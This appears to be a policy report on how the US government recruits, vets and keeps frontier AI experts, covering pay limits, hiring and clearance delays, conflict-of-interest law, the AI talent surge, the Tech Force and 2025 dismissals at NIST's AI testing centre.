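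A larger budget alone would not make the salaries legal. NIST could pay 15 people $292,300, but it could pay someone $1 million only if the president approved critical position pay at that level or Congress passed a new authority. The proposals to widen NIST's existing authority all either keep its present limit or stop at the vice president's salary. Raising 50 experts from the GS maximum to $292,300 would cost only $4.8 million a year, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason the proposals go no higher.

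The reason is more likely political. The president's salary is $400,000, and many voters would object to paying a civil servant two and a half times as much, particularly one who already owned valuable AI company shares. Members of Congress, who earn $174,000, would have to defend the decision while federal employees faced a pay freeze. Agency leaders might also worry that a generous salary would attract people for the wrong reasons, or that an expert would collect it for two years and then return to industry.

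The government has made exceptions to its pay limits before. Doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs can earn up to about $400,000, because the department could not otherwise staff its hospitals. The chief executive of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, earns millions of dollars a year, paid by electricity customers rather than taxpayers. Even so, President Trump called the salary excessive in 2020 and said that the next chief executive should earn no more than $500,000.

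An AI agency could make high pay easier to defend by tying much of it to results and length of service. For example, it could pay an expert $400,000 a year and add a large payment at the end of the fourth year. The payment would partly replace the shares a recruit gives up and reward people for staying after they had learned the job. Congress would have to change the law, because limits on total annual pay would block a payment that large under most existing authorities.

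## Hiring delays, security clearances and rules on owning company shares

Agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job, and closer to seven months if the recruit must have a Top Secret clearance before starting. Some applicants take other jobs in the meantime. Citizenship rules exclude many AI researchers, and recruits who own shares in AI companies usually have to sell them or stay out of the decisions they know most about.

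### From vacancy to first day

Federal hiring took an average of 101 days in fiscal year 2024, and OPM aims to cut that to 80, according to its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). The 2023 average was almost the same and four days longer than in 2021, according to FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*.

OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap* shows how an agency could hire someone in 80 days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) puts the actual average at 101 days, with 55 days up to an accepted offer and 46 days after it.

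| Stage | OPM's suggested maximum | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a new or changed job | None given | No public data |
| Approve the request, check the job description and plan the assessment | 8 days | Part of the 55 days |
| Write and post the notice | 2 days | Part of the 55 days |
| Accept applications | 10 days | Part of the 55 days |
| Screen and rank applicants | 16 days | Part of the 55 days |
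| Interview and choose | 15 days | Part of the 55 days |
| Make a tentative offer | 3 days | Part of the 55 days |
| Begin the background check and make the official offer | 12 days | Part of the 46 days |
| Start work | 14 days | Part of the 46 days |

Agencies make job offers about as quickly as OPM wants, so the delays come after the offer. Recruits need some of that time to give notice and perhaps move to Washington. Most of the rest is vetting and paperwork.

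Even an agency that keeps to OPM's schedule is slow by the standards of a technology company. The schedule allows 34 days between the closing date and a tentative offer. Maya, the fictional graduate, gave up on the Pentagon after hearing nothing for more than five weeks, only slightly longer than the schedule allows.

The average also leaves out some of the worst delays. Before advertising a new kind of job, an agency must classify it, and the Federation of American Scientists says that rewriting an outdated job description can add weeks or months. Few agencies have employed someone to test frontier models, so this delay is probably more common when they hire for that work than when they hire an accountant. The average also excludes failed searches. According to rebuilding.tech, only 51 per cent of USAJOBS postings lead to a hire, and critical technical jobs often take six to nine months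 to fill.

Agencies do not always measure their hiring times accurately. GAO OIG's *Time to Hire* (2026), a review by the inspector general of GAO, the government's main audit office, found that GAO took about 103 days to fill key jobs, including IT jobs, in 2024. GAO's own calculations had left out about 30 per cent of these recruits and used the wrong starting dates for others. An audit office should be better than most agencies at measuring hiring times, so other agencies' figures may be no more reliable.

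Political decisions can also halt hiring. President Trump froze most civilian hiring in January 2025 and extended the freeze to mid-October, with exceptions for national security and some other work, according to the Congressional Research Service. Late budgets have a milder effect. Congress passed 47 stopgap spending laws between fiscal years 2010 and 2022, and some agencies held back on hiring while they waited for a full budget.

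### How agencies lose good technical applicants

In 2024, agencies filled 90 per cent of openly advertised competitive jobs using only a self-rating questionnaire and a résumé check by human resources staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Those staff usually know little about the technical work. They look for résumés that resemble the job notice, so applicants do well if they copy its wording and rate themselves as experts in everything.

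A researcher who has spent three years bypassing AI models' safeguards might describe that work in terms a human resources officer doesn't recognise. She might also give herself four out of five for a skill because she knows people who are better at it. A less capable applicant who gives himself fives would rank above her.

In a subject-matter-expert assessment, people who do similar work help human resources staff decide which skills a new hire needs on the first day, then read the résumés and interview or test the applicants. Only applicants who satisfy the experts count as qualified. The agency then applies veterans' preference and sends the hiring manager a list.

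In the Department of Health and Human Services and Interior Department pilots described earlier, managers received a far higher proportion of qualified applicants, although fewer people qualified overall. Rebuilding.tech reports that hiring took 63 per cent less time across the pilots, and that Interior cut its average selection time from 45 days to 16. Agencies that volunteer for a pilot may be keener and better organised than the rest, so other agencies may see smaller gains.

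The method also takes up the time of experts who are already in short supply. At a centre as small as CAISI, a week of reading résumés takes an engineer away from testing models. Agencies can spread this work by sharing their lists of qualified applicants. OPM planned 28 shared hiring rounds, which it hoped would produce 700 recruits by September 2025.

The rules have improved since the pilots. OPM now restricts self-ratings and wants agencies to use skills-based assessments for 75 per cent of jobs in fiscal year 2026 and all jobs in 2027, up from about 20 per cent in 2024. *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OPM also urged agencies in August 2026 to use AI to hire faster. An AI tool that only matches résumés to job notices will still reject the same good applicants, even if it works faster.

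Some technologists never find the job notice. In GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*, Michael Boyce, who ran an AI team at the Department of Homeland Security, said that many AI experts do not know what the common federal title "IT specialist" means and that technology companies do not use it. His team advertised for an "artificial intelligence technology expert" instead. CAISI's December 2025 notice used both kinds of title, which was clumsy but probably helped people find it.

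### Direct hire for AI jobs

On 29 December 2023, following President Biden's executive order on AI, OPM gave agencies across the government direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs. The authority runs through 2028, according to Mahmood. OPM also let agencies appoint AI staff through the excepted service, but direct hire suits permanent posts better because it leads to a competitive-service job.

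Officials liked the new powers, and Boyce called direct hire instrumental in finding and keeping AI staff. But he gave no hiring times, and the government-wide average hiring time did not fall between 2023 and 2024. That average doesn't show whether direct hire sped up AI hiring, because the roughly 200 AI specialists hired under Biden's drive by then were a tiny fraction of all federal recruits.

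OPM's schedule suggests that direct hire saves only a modest amount of time, because the steps it removes are part of the 16 days for screening applicants. The agency still has to classify the job, interview people and vet the one it chooses. The greater benefit is probably that a manager can appoint a strong applicant whom the standard ranking would have prevented them from choosing.

Direct hire can help only if managers know about it. In 2024, 26 per cent of hiring managers were unaware of the hiring flexibilities open to them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Direct hire can speed up an appointment, but it does not ensure that the agency selects a strong candidate. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* includes guidance, issued in February 2026, on assessing direct-hire applicants.

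### Background checks and security clearances

In a suitability check, officials consider whether a person's character and conduct make them fit for a federal job. A security clearance is separate and allows someone to see classified information, usually at the Secret or Top Secret level. The investigation for Top Secret is deeper than the one for Secret and normally includes interviews with people who know the applicant.

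The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these investigations. The applicant fills in a long form, investigators check records and conduct interviews, and then an official called an adjudicator decides. Official statistics group Secret clearances with other "moderate risk" cases and Top Secret clearances with "high risk" cases. The first four rows below come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which tracks the government's reform of vetting.

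| Measure | Moderate risk, including Secret | High risk, including Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work, April–June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |
| Investigation only, all cases, April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90 per cent of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |
| Whole process for defence contractors, all cases, reported in September 2026 | 197 days (Secret) | 243 days (Top Secret) |

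Adding 148 days to the 55 that agencies take to reach an accepted offer gives 203 days, or nearly seven months, which is within the six to nine months that rebuilding.tech reports for technical jobs. Someone who can start after a preliminary decision waits about 79 days in total, plus any notice period. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of people in the vetting system can start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. An early start is less useful to a tester whose work is classified from the first day.

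Government processing has become faster. High-risk cases took an average of 220 days in the summer of 2025. The backlog of investigations also fell, from 725,000 in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis* (2026), but it has since begun to grow again. The Performance Accountability Council puts the April–June backlog at 121,000 in its main report and over 152,000 in its supplement. It attributes the increase to more requests and to alerts about people who already hold clearances.

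GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) warned of significant problems with the reliability of clearance data, which is another reason to treat these figures as approximate. GAO has also found that agencies missed their time goals for nearly every phase, and that Top Secret cases took longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

ClearanceJobs breaks the 243 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance into 20 to begin the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to make the final decision. Faster investigations alone would therefore leave contractors with a long wait. DCSA said that AI was speeding up its checks, with people reviewing the small decisions that the software makes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*), but the official averages are still in months.

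Foreign ties can delay a security clearance or lead to its denial. Adjudicators consider close relatives abroad, foreign property and loyalty to another country, and they worry more if the country spies heavily on the United States. None of these automatically disqualifies an applicant, but investigators may need longer to check them. This probably affects AI researchers more than most applicants, because so many of them studied or grew up abroad.

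Past drug use doesn't automatically rule out a clearance either. Federal guidance tells adjudicators to weigh how recent and frequent it was, and whether the person is likely to do it again. But the law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses controlled drugs unlawfully. Marijuana use that is legal under California law can still count against an applicant in a federal investigation. Lying about past use is often worse than the use itself, since it suggests the applicant can't be trusted.

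Much frontier AI work needs no clearance. CAISI's staff can measure a model's general abilities, attack its safeguards and write standards without seeing classified information. People need clearances to work on the NSA's classified cyber test, to compare a model's answers with classified weapons research, or to read intelligence about foreign AI projects. An agency could let most recruits start on unclassified work while it cleared those who needed more access. Requiring Top Secret clearances for everyone would make staffing more flexible later, but it would delay every recruit.

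### The queue at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect government networks and essential services such as power and water. In September 2026, about 250 of its recruits were waiting for security clearances. Nick Andersen, its acting director, said the agency had already screened and hired them (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term and urgently needed replacements. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported that the recruits would help rebuild its core teams.

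The 250 would fill more than 40 per cent of the roughly 600 jobs that the homeland security secretary had promised in June to refill. They are good evidence that a federal agency can attract applicants for security work, even soon after heavy cuts. Most were probably not frontier AI experts, so they are weaker evidence that a tester at OpenAI would join.

The queue could reflect normal vetting times. At the average speed, vetting for a Top Secret job that began when the secretary made his promise in late June would have finished in late November. But a recruit with a job offer and no start date can still take another job. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, more cautiously calls them "prospective hires". It is unclear how many dropped out. The Performance Accountability Council itself says that many qualified candidates have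 given up on government jobs because of vetting, but it has no count either.

An agency could avoid security clearance queues by getting likely recruits cleared before it needs them. Moving an existing clearance between parts of the Pentagon takes only about two days.

### The citizenship requirement

The Congressional Research Service explains that applicants for competitive-service jobs must usually be US citizens. The excepted service is slightly more open. Congress's annual spending laws restrict federal pay for non-citizens, with exceptions including permanent residents seeking citizenship. Non-citizens can't hold security clearances, though agencies occasionally give them limited access to specific classified information.

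No good figure exists for the share of frontier AI researchers that these rules exclude. The think tank MacroPolo came closest when it studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the strongest researchers working at US institutions, about 37 per cent earned their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China. If everyone with a foreign first degree were a foreign citizen, the rules would exclude more than 60 per cent of this group. The true share is probably lower, because many immigrants have become citizens, but still likely to be large.

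The rule makes more sense for some jobs than for others. An evaluator who handles intelligence about Chinese models could be a serious risk if a foreign government pressured their family. The risk is much lower for someone who writes public test software. Even so, unreleased models are valuable secrets, and AI companies might share less with an agency if they thought its hiring was careless.

### The law on financial conflicts

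A recruit from a frontier AI company will probably own shares in a company that the agency oversees. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, it is a crime for federal employees to participate personally and substantially in a matter that they know would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The law also covers the financial interests of a spouse or minor child, and of any organisation the employee is negotiating with for a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years if the offence is wilful.

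The law covers advice and investigation as well as final decisions, so an evaluator who owns OpenAI shares could not test an OpenAI model even if a colleague signed the report. The law also covers rules aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies. There are only about five frontier developers, so a safety standard for all of them could affect the value of the evaluator's shares just as a decision about OpenAI alone could.

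The simplest solution is recusal, which means staying out of the matter. This works in a large agency where one specialist can replace another. CAISI's six teams probably have only four or five people each, so one recusal could remove a fifth of a team, perhaps including the person who best understands the model.

Employees who sell their shares still face other restrictions. Ethics rules normally keep new employees out of cases involving their former employer for a year, or half of a two-year term, unless an official authorises them to take part. Someone who starts job talks with Google near the end of the term must also drop any work that affects Google.

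An agency can waive the criminal conflict-of-interest law in writing if it decides that the financial interest is too small to affect the employee's integrity. That is hard to argue when the shares are worth many times the employee's salary. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, then its AI adviser, a waiver to work on AI policy while keeping some AI investments. Critics complained that his advice could benefit his own firm. If a regulator relied on such waivers, companies could easily use them to challenge its decisions in court.

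Selling the shares is the cleanest solution, and the employee can often postpone the tax on the sale. If the Office of Government Ethics issues a certificate of divestiture before the sale, the employee can put the proceeds into government bonds or approved diversified funds and owe no capital gains tax until they sell those. The federal tax on a gain of $5 million would normally be about $1.2 million, so postponing it is a considerable benefit to an employee who wanted to diversify anyway.

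But a certificate helps only people who can sell their shares. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, although employees may face limits on when they can sell. Shares in a private company are harder to sell because the company often has to approve the sale, and employees may have to wait for it to organise one. Even a small holding of unlisted shares can be a problem, because the exemption that lets government employees work on a matter if they own no more than $15,000 of shares in the companies directly involved covers only listed shares.

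Unvested shares pose less of a legal problem, because employees lose them when they leave, but that loss makes joining the government less attractive financially. Stock units are harder to handle at some private companies, where they become shares only after the company lists on an exchange. A former employee may have worked long enough to earn them and still be unable to sell, so their wealth depends on the company throughout their time in government. If a company let shares keep vesting during government service, it would create the same conflict of interest and might also break 18 U.S.C. 209, which bars outside employers from supplementing a federal salary.

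Supporters of strict rules can point to how much money an evaluator could lose. If a bad test result lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent, an evaluator with $16 million of its stock (roughly the average award of restricted stock units) would lose $160,000, most of a year's pay at the top of the General Schedule. Most evaluators would probably still report the result honestly, but the public could not tell which ones had, and rival companies would have good reason to object to being tested by people who own Anthropic stock.

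Mahmood claims that having to sell shares deters AI experts. This is plausible, especially for people who expect the shares to rise, but he cites only the ethics regulation, which does not show how many candidates it has deterred. Many researchers would lose far more by giving up unvested shares than by selling the ones they own, and looser ethics rules would not let them keep the unvested shares.

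Congress could fix the practical problems without letting evaluators keep a stake in the companies they test. It could require large AI developers to buy back the shares of staff who join the government, at an independently assessed price, and extend tax deferral to stock units that pay out on departure. Some banks already let staff who leave for public service collect deferred pay early. If AI companies did the same, it would reduce the cost of leaving by much more than a change in the ethics rules. But a regulator's staff would then arrive with a large payment from a company they were about to oversee. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring companies to offer the same terms to everyone who leaves for public service, whatever job they take.

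## What recruitment drives have delivered, from the 2024 AI talent surge to the Tech Force

The government can recruit technologists when it tries. President Biden's AI talent surge brought in more than 250 people in its first year, and the Trump administration's Tech Force had about 500 engineers at work by November 2026. But most of these recruits build software, advise officials or help agencies use AI. The official totals do not show how many could test frontier models, or how many joined an organisation that tests them.

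### The AI talent surge

Biden ordered the AI talent surge in October 2023 as part of a wider AI executive order. The main account is the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a progress report sent to him the following April. Officials wanted people who could help agencies use AI, write and enforce AI policy, and support research. The task force sought economists, sociologists, lawyers, programme managers and technical recruiters as well as data scientists and software engineers. A single website directed applicants to the openings, and agencies recruited at shared job fairs. About 30 per cent of AI job notices used the direct-hire authority that OPM granted.

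In the month after Biden's order, applications for AI jobs rose by an average of 288 per cent. The U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team, reported a rise of 2,325 per cent. It had 507 applicants with AI-related skills, so if the percentage refers to that group, only about 21 had applied in the earlier period.

Interest lasted beyond the first month. OPM reported that a job fair in October 2024 had more than 2,000 registered attendees and a waiting list of about 3,400. Jennifer Anastasoff, whose organisation leads the group behind the fairs, said in Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* that she had heard for a decade that people with these skills did not want to work in government, but "the answer is they do." But the fairs began after technology companies laid off many workers in 2023, so some attendees may have come because they needed a job,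 which most frontier researchers did not.

By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people directly, and the government's special technology programmes had hired another 22. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) put the total at over 200 that July. OPM gave the last reliable total in November, when it said that more than 250 "AI Practitioners" had started work. These counts cover both "AI" roles and "AI-enabling" roles, which are those whose main duties contribute to successful and responsible use of AI.

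Agencies outside the Pentagon planned to hire more than 500 others by the end of September 2025, and said they currently needed a further 350. Reaching 500 would have taken about 38 hires a month from September 2024. Between late July and mid-November 2024, the published total, which is rounded, grew by only about 14 a month. The surge was probably well behind its goal even before Trump froze most civilian hiring in January 2025.

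The task force had asked Congress for money and proposed a technical recruiting team to work across the government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going*. Without that money or team, the surge relied heavily on agencies' own budgets and human resources offices.

### Who the surge hired

The Digital Service sent senior technologists to improve public services. It helped the Department of Veterans Affairs hire AI staff and worked on three generative AI pilots at the Department of Homeland Security. It planned to take on only about eight AI recruits by the summer of 2024, about one for every 60 applicants with AI-related skills. The low number may reflect few vacancies or very high standards, but not a shortage of applicants. Trump turned the Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service on his first day back in office.

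Presidential Innovation Fellows are experienced people from industry who spend a year advising an agency. GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI* describes a class of 21 who went to 14 agencies to work on technology in general. A second class of 11, in June 2024, worked only on AI. According to GovCIO's *Presidential Innovation Fellows Tackle Federal AI in New Cohort* (2024), they advised the leaders of agencies including the Justice, State and Energy departments. That experience could help a regulator, but advising a department on adopting AI is a different job from looking for dangerous abilities in a new model.

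The U.S. Digital Corps hires early-career people for two years and then moves them into permanent federal jobs. It planned to hire 80 people in 2024, 52 of them for AI-related roles. The class had 70 fellows, according to the Institute for Law & AI's paper *US Tech Force*. In July 2026 the corps graduated its largest class so far (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). This was presumably the 2024 class, because the corps had not brought in a new one under Trump by May 2026. These fellows stayed in government longer than most surge recruits. A former official who helped to hire about 250 surge recruits estimated in April 2025 that only a tenth of them were still in government (Bennett, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*).

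The Department of Homeland Security came closest to meeting a clear hiring target. In February 2024 it set out to hire 50 people for a new AI Corps, using direct-hire authority. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) reported the first recruits that June. By mid-December the department had hired 39, with six or eight more on the way, according to Axios' *Mayorkas unveils new chatbot for Homeland Security staff* (2024).

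The AI Corps also attracted experienced people. Early recruits listed by HSToday include a product manager from Google, a senior data scientist from a defence contractor and the former chief technology officer of the U.S. Naval Observatory. One had more than 25 years' experience in fields including machine learning and cybersecurity, which is closer to what a testing centre needs. The team helped build a chatbot for department staff and looked for ways to use AI against fentanyl trafficking and online child abuse. The Corps's success in recruiting is good evidence that a federal agency can hire senior technologists at federal salaries, but weaker evidence that it can hire people who have trained or attacked frontier models.

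### The Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM announced the Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for two-year terms. OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* describes it as an "elite corps of 1,000 early-career engineers". The announced pay was $150,000 to $200,000 a year, and OPM hoped recruits would start as soon as March, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force' aims to* (2025).

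The government had lost almost 20,000 technology workers in the previous year's cuts, so even 1,000 recruits would replace only about one in 20. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called the programme a "Band-Aid solution" in *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration's Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*.

OPM named 29 companies as its first partners, including OpenAI, Google's public sector business, Meta and xAI. There were about 40 by May 2026. The companies offer training and mentoring, and some agree to consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards. They can also lend managers, who take unpaid leave and may keep their unvested shares.

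Few managers had joined by May. Three or four were in the final steps of hiring, and FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) reported that at least 15 were in the pipeline. Staff on loan from companies would be hard to use in a regulator. *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), which sets the rules for fellows at the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, applies the usual conflict-of-interest law to them, so a manager on leave from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models.

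OPM does much of the selection itself. Applicants take a standard technical test, and those who pass go through a résumé review and interviews. OPM then gives agencies a shared list of the successful candidates. In April, the Treasury's chief information officer said he had already recruited more than 100 people from what he called "likely the strongest pool of technical talent ever assembled in government", according to *OPM Is Floating Hundreds of Tech Force Candidates to Agencies*, a FedScoop report reposted by The Jackpot. His counterpart at the housing department told FedScoop he would hire 50 to 100 if he could.

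The recruits' seniority is more doubtful. They generally join at GS-14, near the top of the General Schedule, while Digital Corps fellows in Washington start at GS-9 on $86,000. The candidates include recent graduates, and a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW (*Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*, 2026) that they lacked the usual skills and experience for GS-14. The government has in effect used a senior grade to offer young engineers a better salary, which may be sensible in a competitive market but makes the grade a poor measure of their ability.

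### Why it took so long to start

By late May 2026, agencies had chosen about 200 people for the Tech Force, but only ten had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by mid-November, half the original goal, according to *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (Alder, 2026). Kupor, OPM's director, said the programme was going really well.

OPM found candidates faster than agencies could hire them. It circulated more than 700 names in April. In June, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that 911 Tech Force candidates were available.

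*Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, explains why shared candidate lists often stall. Each agency still holds its own interviews and makes its own offers. Some agencies do not trust tests they did not run, so they screen candidates again. Managers may not know a list exists, because the hiring software does not prompt them to look for one.

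In the ten years before the government ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme in 2025, about half of its finalists on average never got a federal job, according to LawAI. OPM selected the finalists, but agencies had to choose whom to hire, pay their salaries and give OPM another $8,000 for each hire. The Tech Force also depends on agencies' budgets, so a qualified applicant may not be hired because no agency has money for the post.

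Ordinary federal rules caused other delays. The Energy Department's chief information officer said that onboarding took too long even after OPM had found a candidate. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He was temporarily placed on administrative leave over the post, which may discourage other officials from reporting problems.

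OPM has tried to speed up agency hiring. In a June memo, Kupor told agencies to check the existing lists before advertising similar jobs and to put a senior official in charge of each priority occupation. This could shorten the wait for candidates OPM has already found, but it does not add people with experience testing frontier models.

### The War Force and permanent jobs

In June 2026 OPM and the Pentagon opened War Force, a separate Tech Force track that aimed to recruit hundreds of young engineers. They would serve for two years, mostly from Washington, and help carry out the Pentagon's AI strategy, according to Defense One's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026). MeriTalk (2026) gives the salary range as $125,776 to $197,200. Applicants had to be US citizens who could obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance.

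Some War Force engineers will work with "frontier AI", but they will mainly deploy it. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes people who connect AI, data systems and other software to military operations. Engineers who do this well will learn a lot about how models fail in use. That experience could be useful to a testing centre, but the centre would still need people who know how to search models for abilities that nobody has noticed yet.

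Applications closed on 10 July. Agencies' experience with other Tech Force candidates suggests that many of those selected will have waited months to start, especially if their jobs required a full clearance.

Tech Force members also have no right to a federal job when their term ends. Under its rules, the Commerce Department can extend a two-year appointment to at most four years, after which the employee must find another post. A House bill introduced in November 2026 would give federal technology fellows a faster route into permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

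The White House could help without Congress. LawAI suggests an executive order granting "non-competitive eligibility" to people who complete the programme. They could then take a competitive-service job they qualified for without competing against the public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. This eligibility usually lasts one to three years. It would help a testing agency keep an engineer who had spent two years learning how to evaluate models, but an AI company could still offer a higher salary.

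### The two drives compared

| | AI talent surge | Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Target | More than 500 further hires outside the Pentagon by September 2025 | About 1,000 in the first group |
| Result | More than 250 at work after a year | About 500 at work after 11 months |
| Seniority | New graduates to senior advisers | Mostly early-career, with a few managers lent by companies |
| Cost | No overall figure; Digital Corps fellows started on $86,000 | About $75 million to $100 million a year in salaries (derived) |
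| Permanence | Permanent jobs, temporary posts of up to four years, and fellowships of one or two years | Two years, with possible extension to four |

The Tech Force produced about twice as many recruits as the 2024 surge in slightly less time. But it also hires people for general software work, while the surge counted only jobs with some connection to AI, so the higher total doesn't make the Tech Force twice as successful. The surge also brought in more senior people and gave more of its recruits a direct path to a permanent job.

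The Tech Force's cost in the table is the advertised salary range multiplied by 500 people. It is close to the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for a fully equipped testing centre, including computing and support staff. Agencies found the money for these engineers without a special appropriation, which weakens the claim that the government cannot afford a large technical staff. But they spread the cost over many budgets, and each agency was paying for help with its own work. A testing centre needs the money in one budget, for work that benefits the whole government.

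### How many recruits could test a frontier model?

The task force's table of hires, the White House's July 2024 figure and OPM's November 2024 figure do not show how many recruits could evaluate frontier models, or how many joined AISI, as the federal testing centre was then called. Kupor's figure of 500 for the Tech Force has no such breakdown either. OPM and the Commerce Department could probably work out the numbers from job descriptions and personnel records.

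Some surge recruits may well have joined AISI, which was hiring during the same period. The task force told Biden that new employees would be "ensuring powerful AI models are safe for the public". But the White House's examples of their work were using AI to speed up permits, advising on AI investments and writing policy on the government's use of AI. Bennett also cites shorter waits for Social Security, simpler tax filing and better tracking of veterans' medical care. None of these examples involves judging whether a model is safe to release.

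Tech Force candidates seem even less likely to be evaluators. OPM's June lists contained 431 software engineers, 209 data analysts and 271 project managers, but none of the lists was for people who test models. LawAI also concluded that the programme focused more on modernising old computer systems than on the kind of work CAISI did.

Counts of "AI and AI-enabling" hires, even if accurate, would not show how many frontier AI experts the government recruited. The task force expected 34 Innovation Fellows in 2024 and included all of them in its AI table, although 21 belonged to the class that worked on technology in general. Of the 86 fellows it counted from that programme and the Digital Corps, it classed only 35 as "AI-specific" and the other 51 as "AI-enabling". Even an AI-specific fellow might never have tested a model.

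The Pentagon planned to hire more than 2,500 AI and AI-enabling staff by the end of fiscal year 2024 and more than 9,000 by the end of 2025. Frontier companies employ only hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, so this broad category must have mostly covered other kinds of work.

The total number of hires therefore doesn't settle whether the critics are right. If one in 20 of the Tech Force's 500 engineers could design tests of frontier models, the government would have gained 25 such people, about as many staff as CAISI's entire budget would support, but if only one in 250 could, it would have gained two.

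A testing agency also needs ordinary software engineers to work under a few experienced researchers, and both drives suggest that the government could fill many of these engineering jobs. Finding people to lead the work is harder, and was not the main purpose of either drive.

About 440 Tech Force engineers started work between June and mid-November 2026, but CAISSI had no openings at the end of September. A shortage of willing experts can't explain why the centre wasn't advertising for them. Its small budget and uncertain future are more likely reasons, but it's unclear whether good evaluators would have applied if it had been hiring.

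OPM could test that directly by creating a Tech Force list for model evaluators. It has already added cybersecurity jobs at agencies' request, and Kupor said in November that he wanted more tracks for particular departments. LawAI thinks evaluation work would attract strong candidates because it offers experience that is hard to get outside government. Researchers who know the field would have to design the assessment, since a standard coding test would not identify people with the right skills.

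Twenty evaluators on the maximum General Schedule salary would cost about $3.9 million a year, almost two-fifths of CAISI's annual appropriation. Under the Tech Force's current rules, the Commerce Department would have to pay this.

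## The 2025 layoffs, later departures and the problem of keeping staff

Most of the AI specialists the government recruited in 2024 had probably left by April 2025. Dismissals, closed offices and political disputes explain when they left better than pay does. The testing centre at NIST fared better in the 2025 dismissals than almost anyone expected, but in 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing most of its test results and stopped hiring.

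### Why recent recruits are the easiest to dismiss

In early 2025, an agency dismissing a permanent employee for poor performance normally had to give notice, hear the employee's reply and defend its decision before an independent tribunal if the employee appealed. To dismiss a probationary employee, it only had to state in writing what was wrong with the person's work or conduct. A probationary employee could appeal on a few narrow grounds, such as political discrimination. Probation usually lasted one year in the competitive service and could last two in the excepted service.

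Few people on a new team have finished probation. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), as the testing centre was then called, was barely a year old in February 2025, and most of its staff were still on probation, according to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. During probation, a researcher with ten years' experience in industry had no more protection than a new graduate. Most of a new AI regulator's staff would have equally little protection in its first year or two.

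In April 2025 President Trump also made it harder to get through probation. Until then, employees passed automatically unless the agency acted against them. Under his order, the agency must certify in writing that keeping the employee serves the public interest. Without that certification the job ends, so an agency can lose a good engineer because a busy manager missed the deadline.

Formal layoffs also tended to fall on newcomers. The rules in force in 2025 ranked employees mainly by type of appointment, veterans' preference and length of service, so a recent recruit without military service usually ranked below a long-serving colleague.

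### The dismissals at NIST

In February 2025 NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15 per cent of its roughly 3,400 employees. Axios reported that they included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, the programme that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. It said the cuts left the AI Safety Institute "gutted".

It was unclear whether the administration objected to the institute's work. Vice President Vance had just told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the institute's staff had not been invited to the summit. But the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was dismissing probationary employees across the government. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) noted that the institute's staff might simply have been the easiest to fire.

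The cuts in early March were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 2 per cent of its workforce, including 42 in the CHIPS offices. Axios reported that none of the 73 were technical staff.

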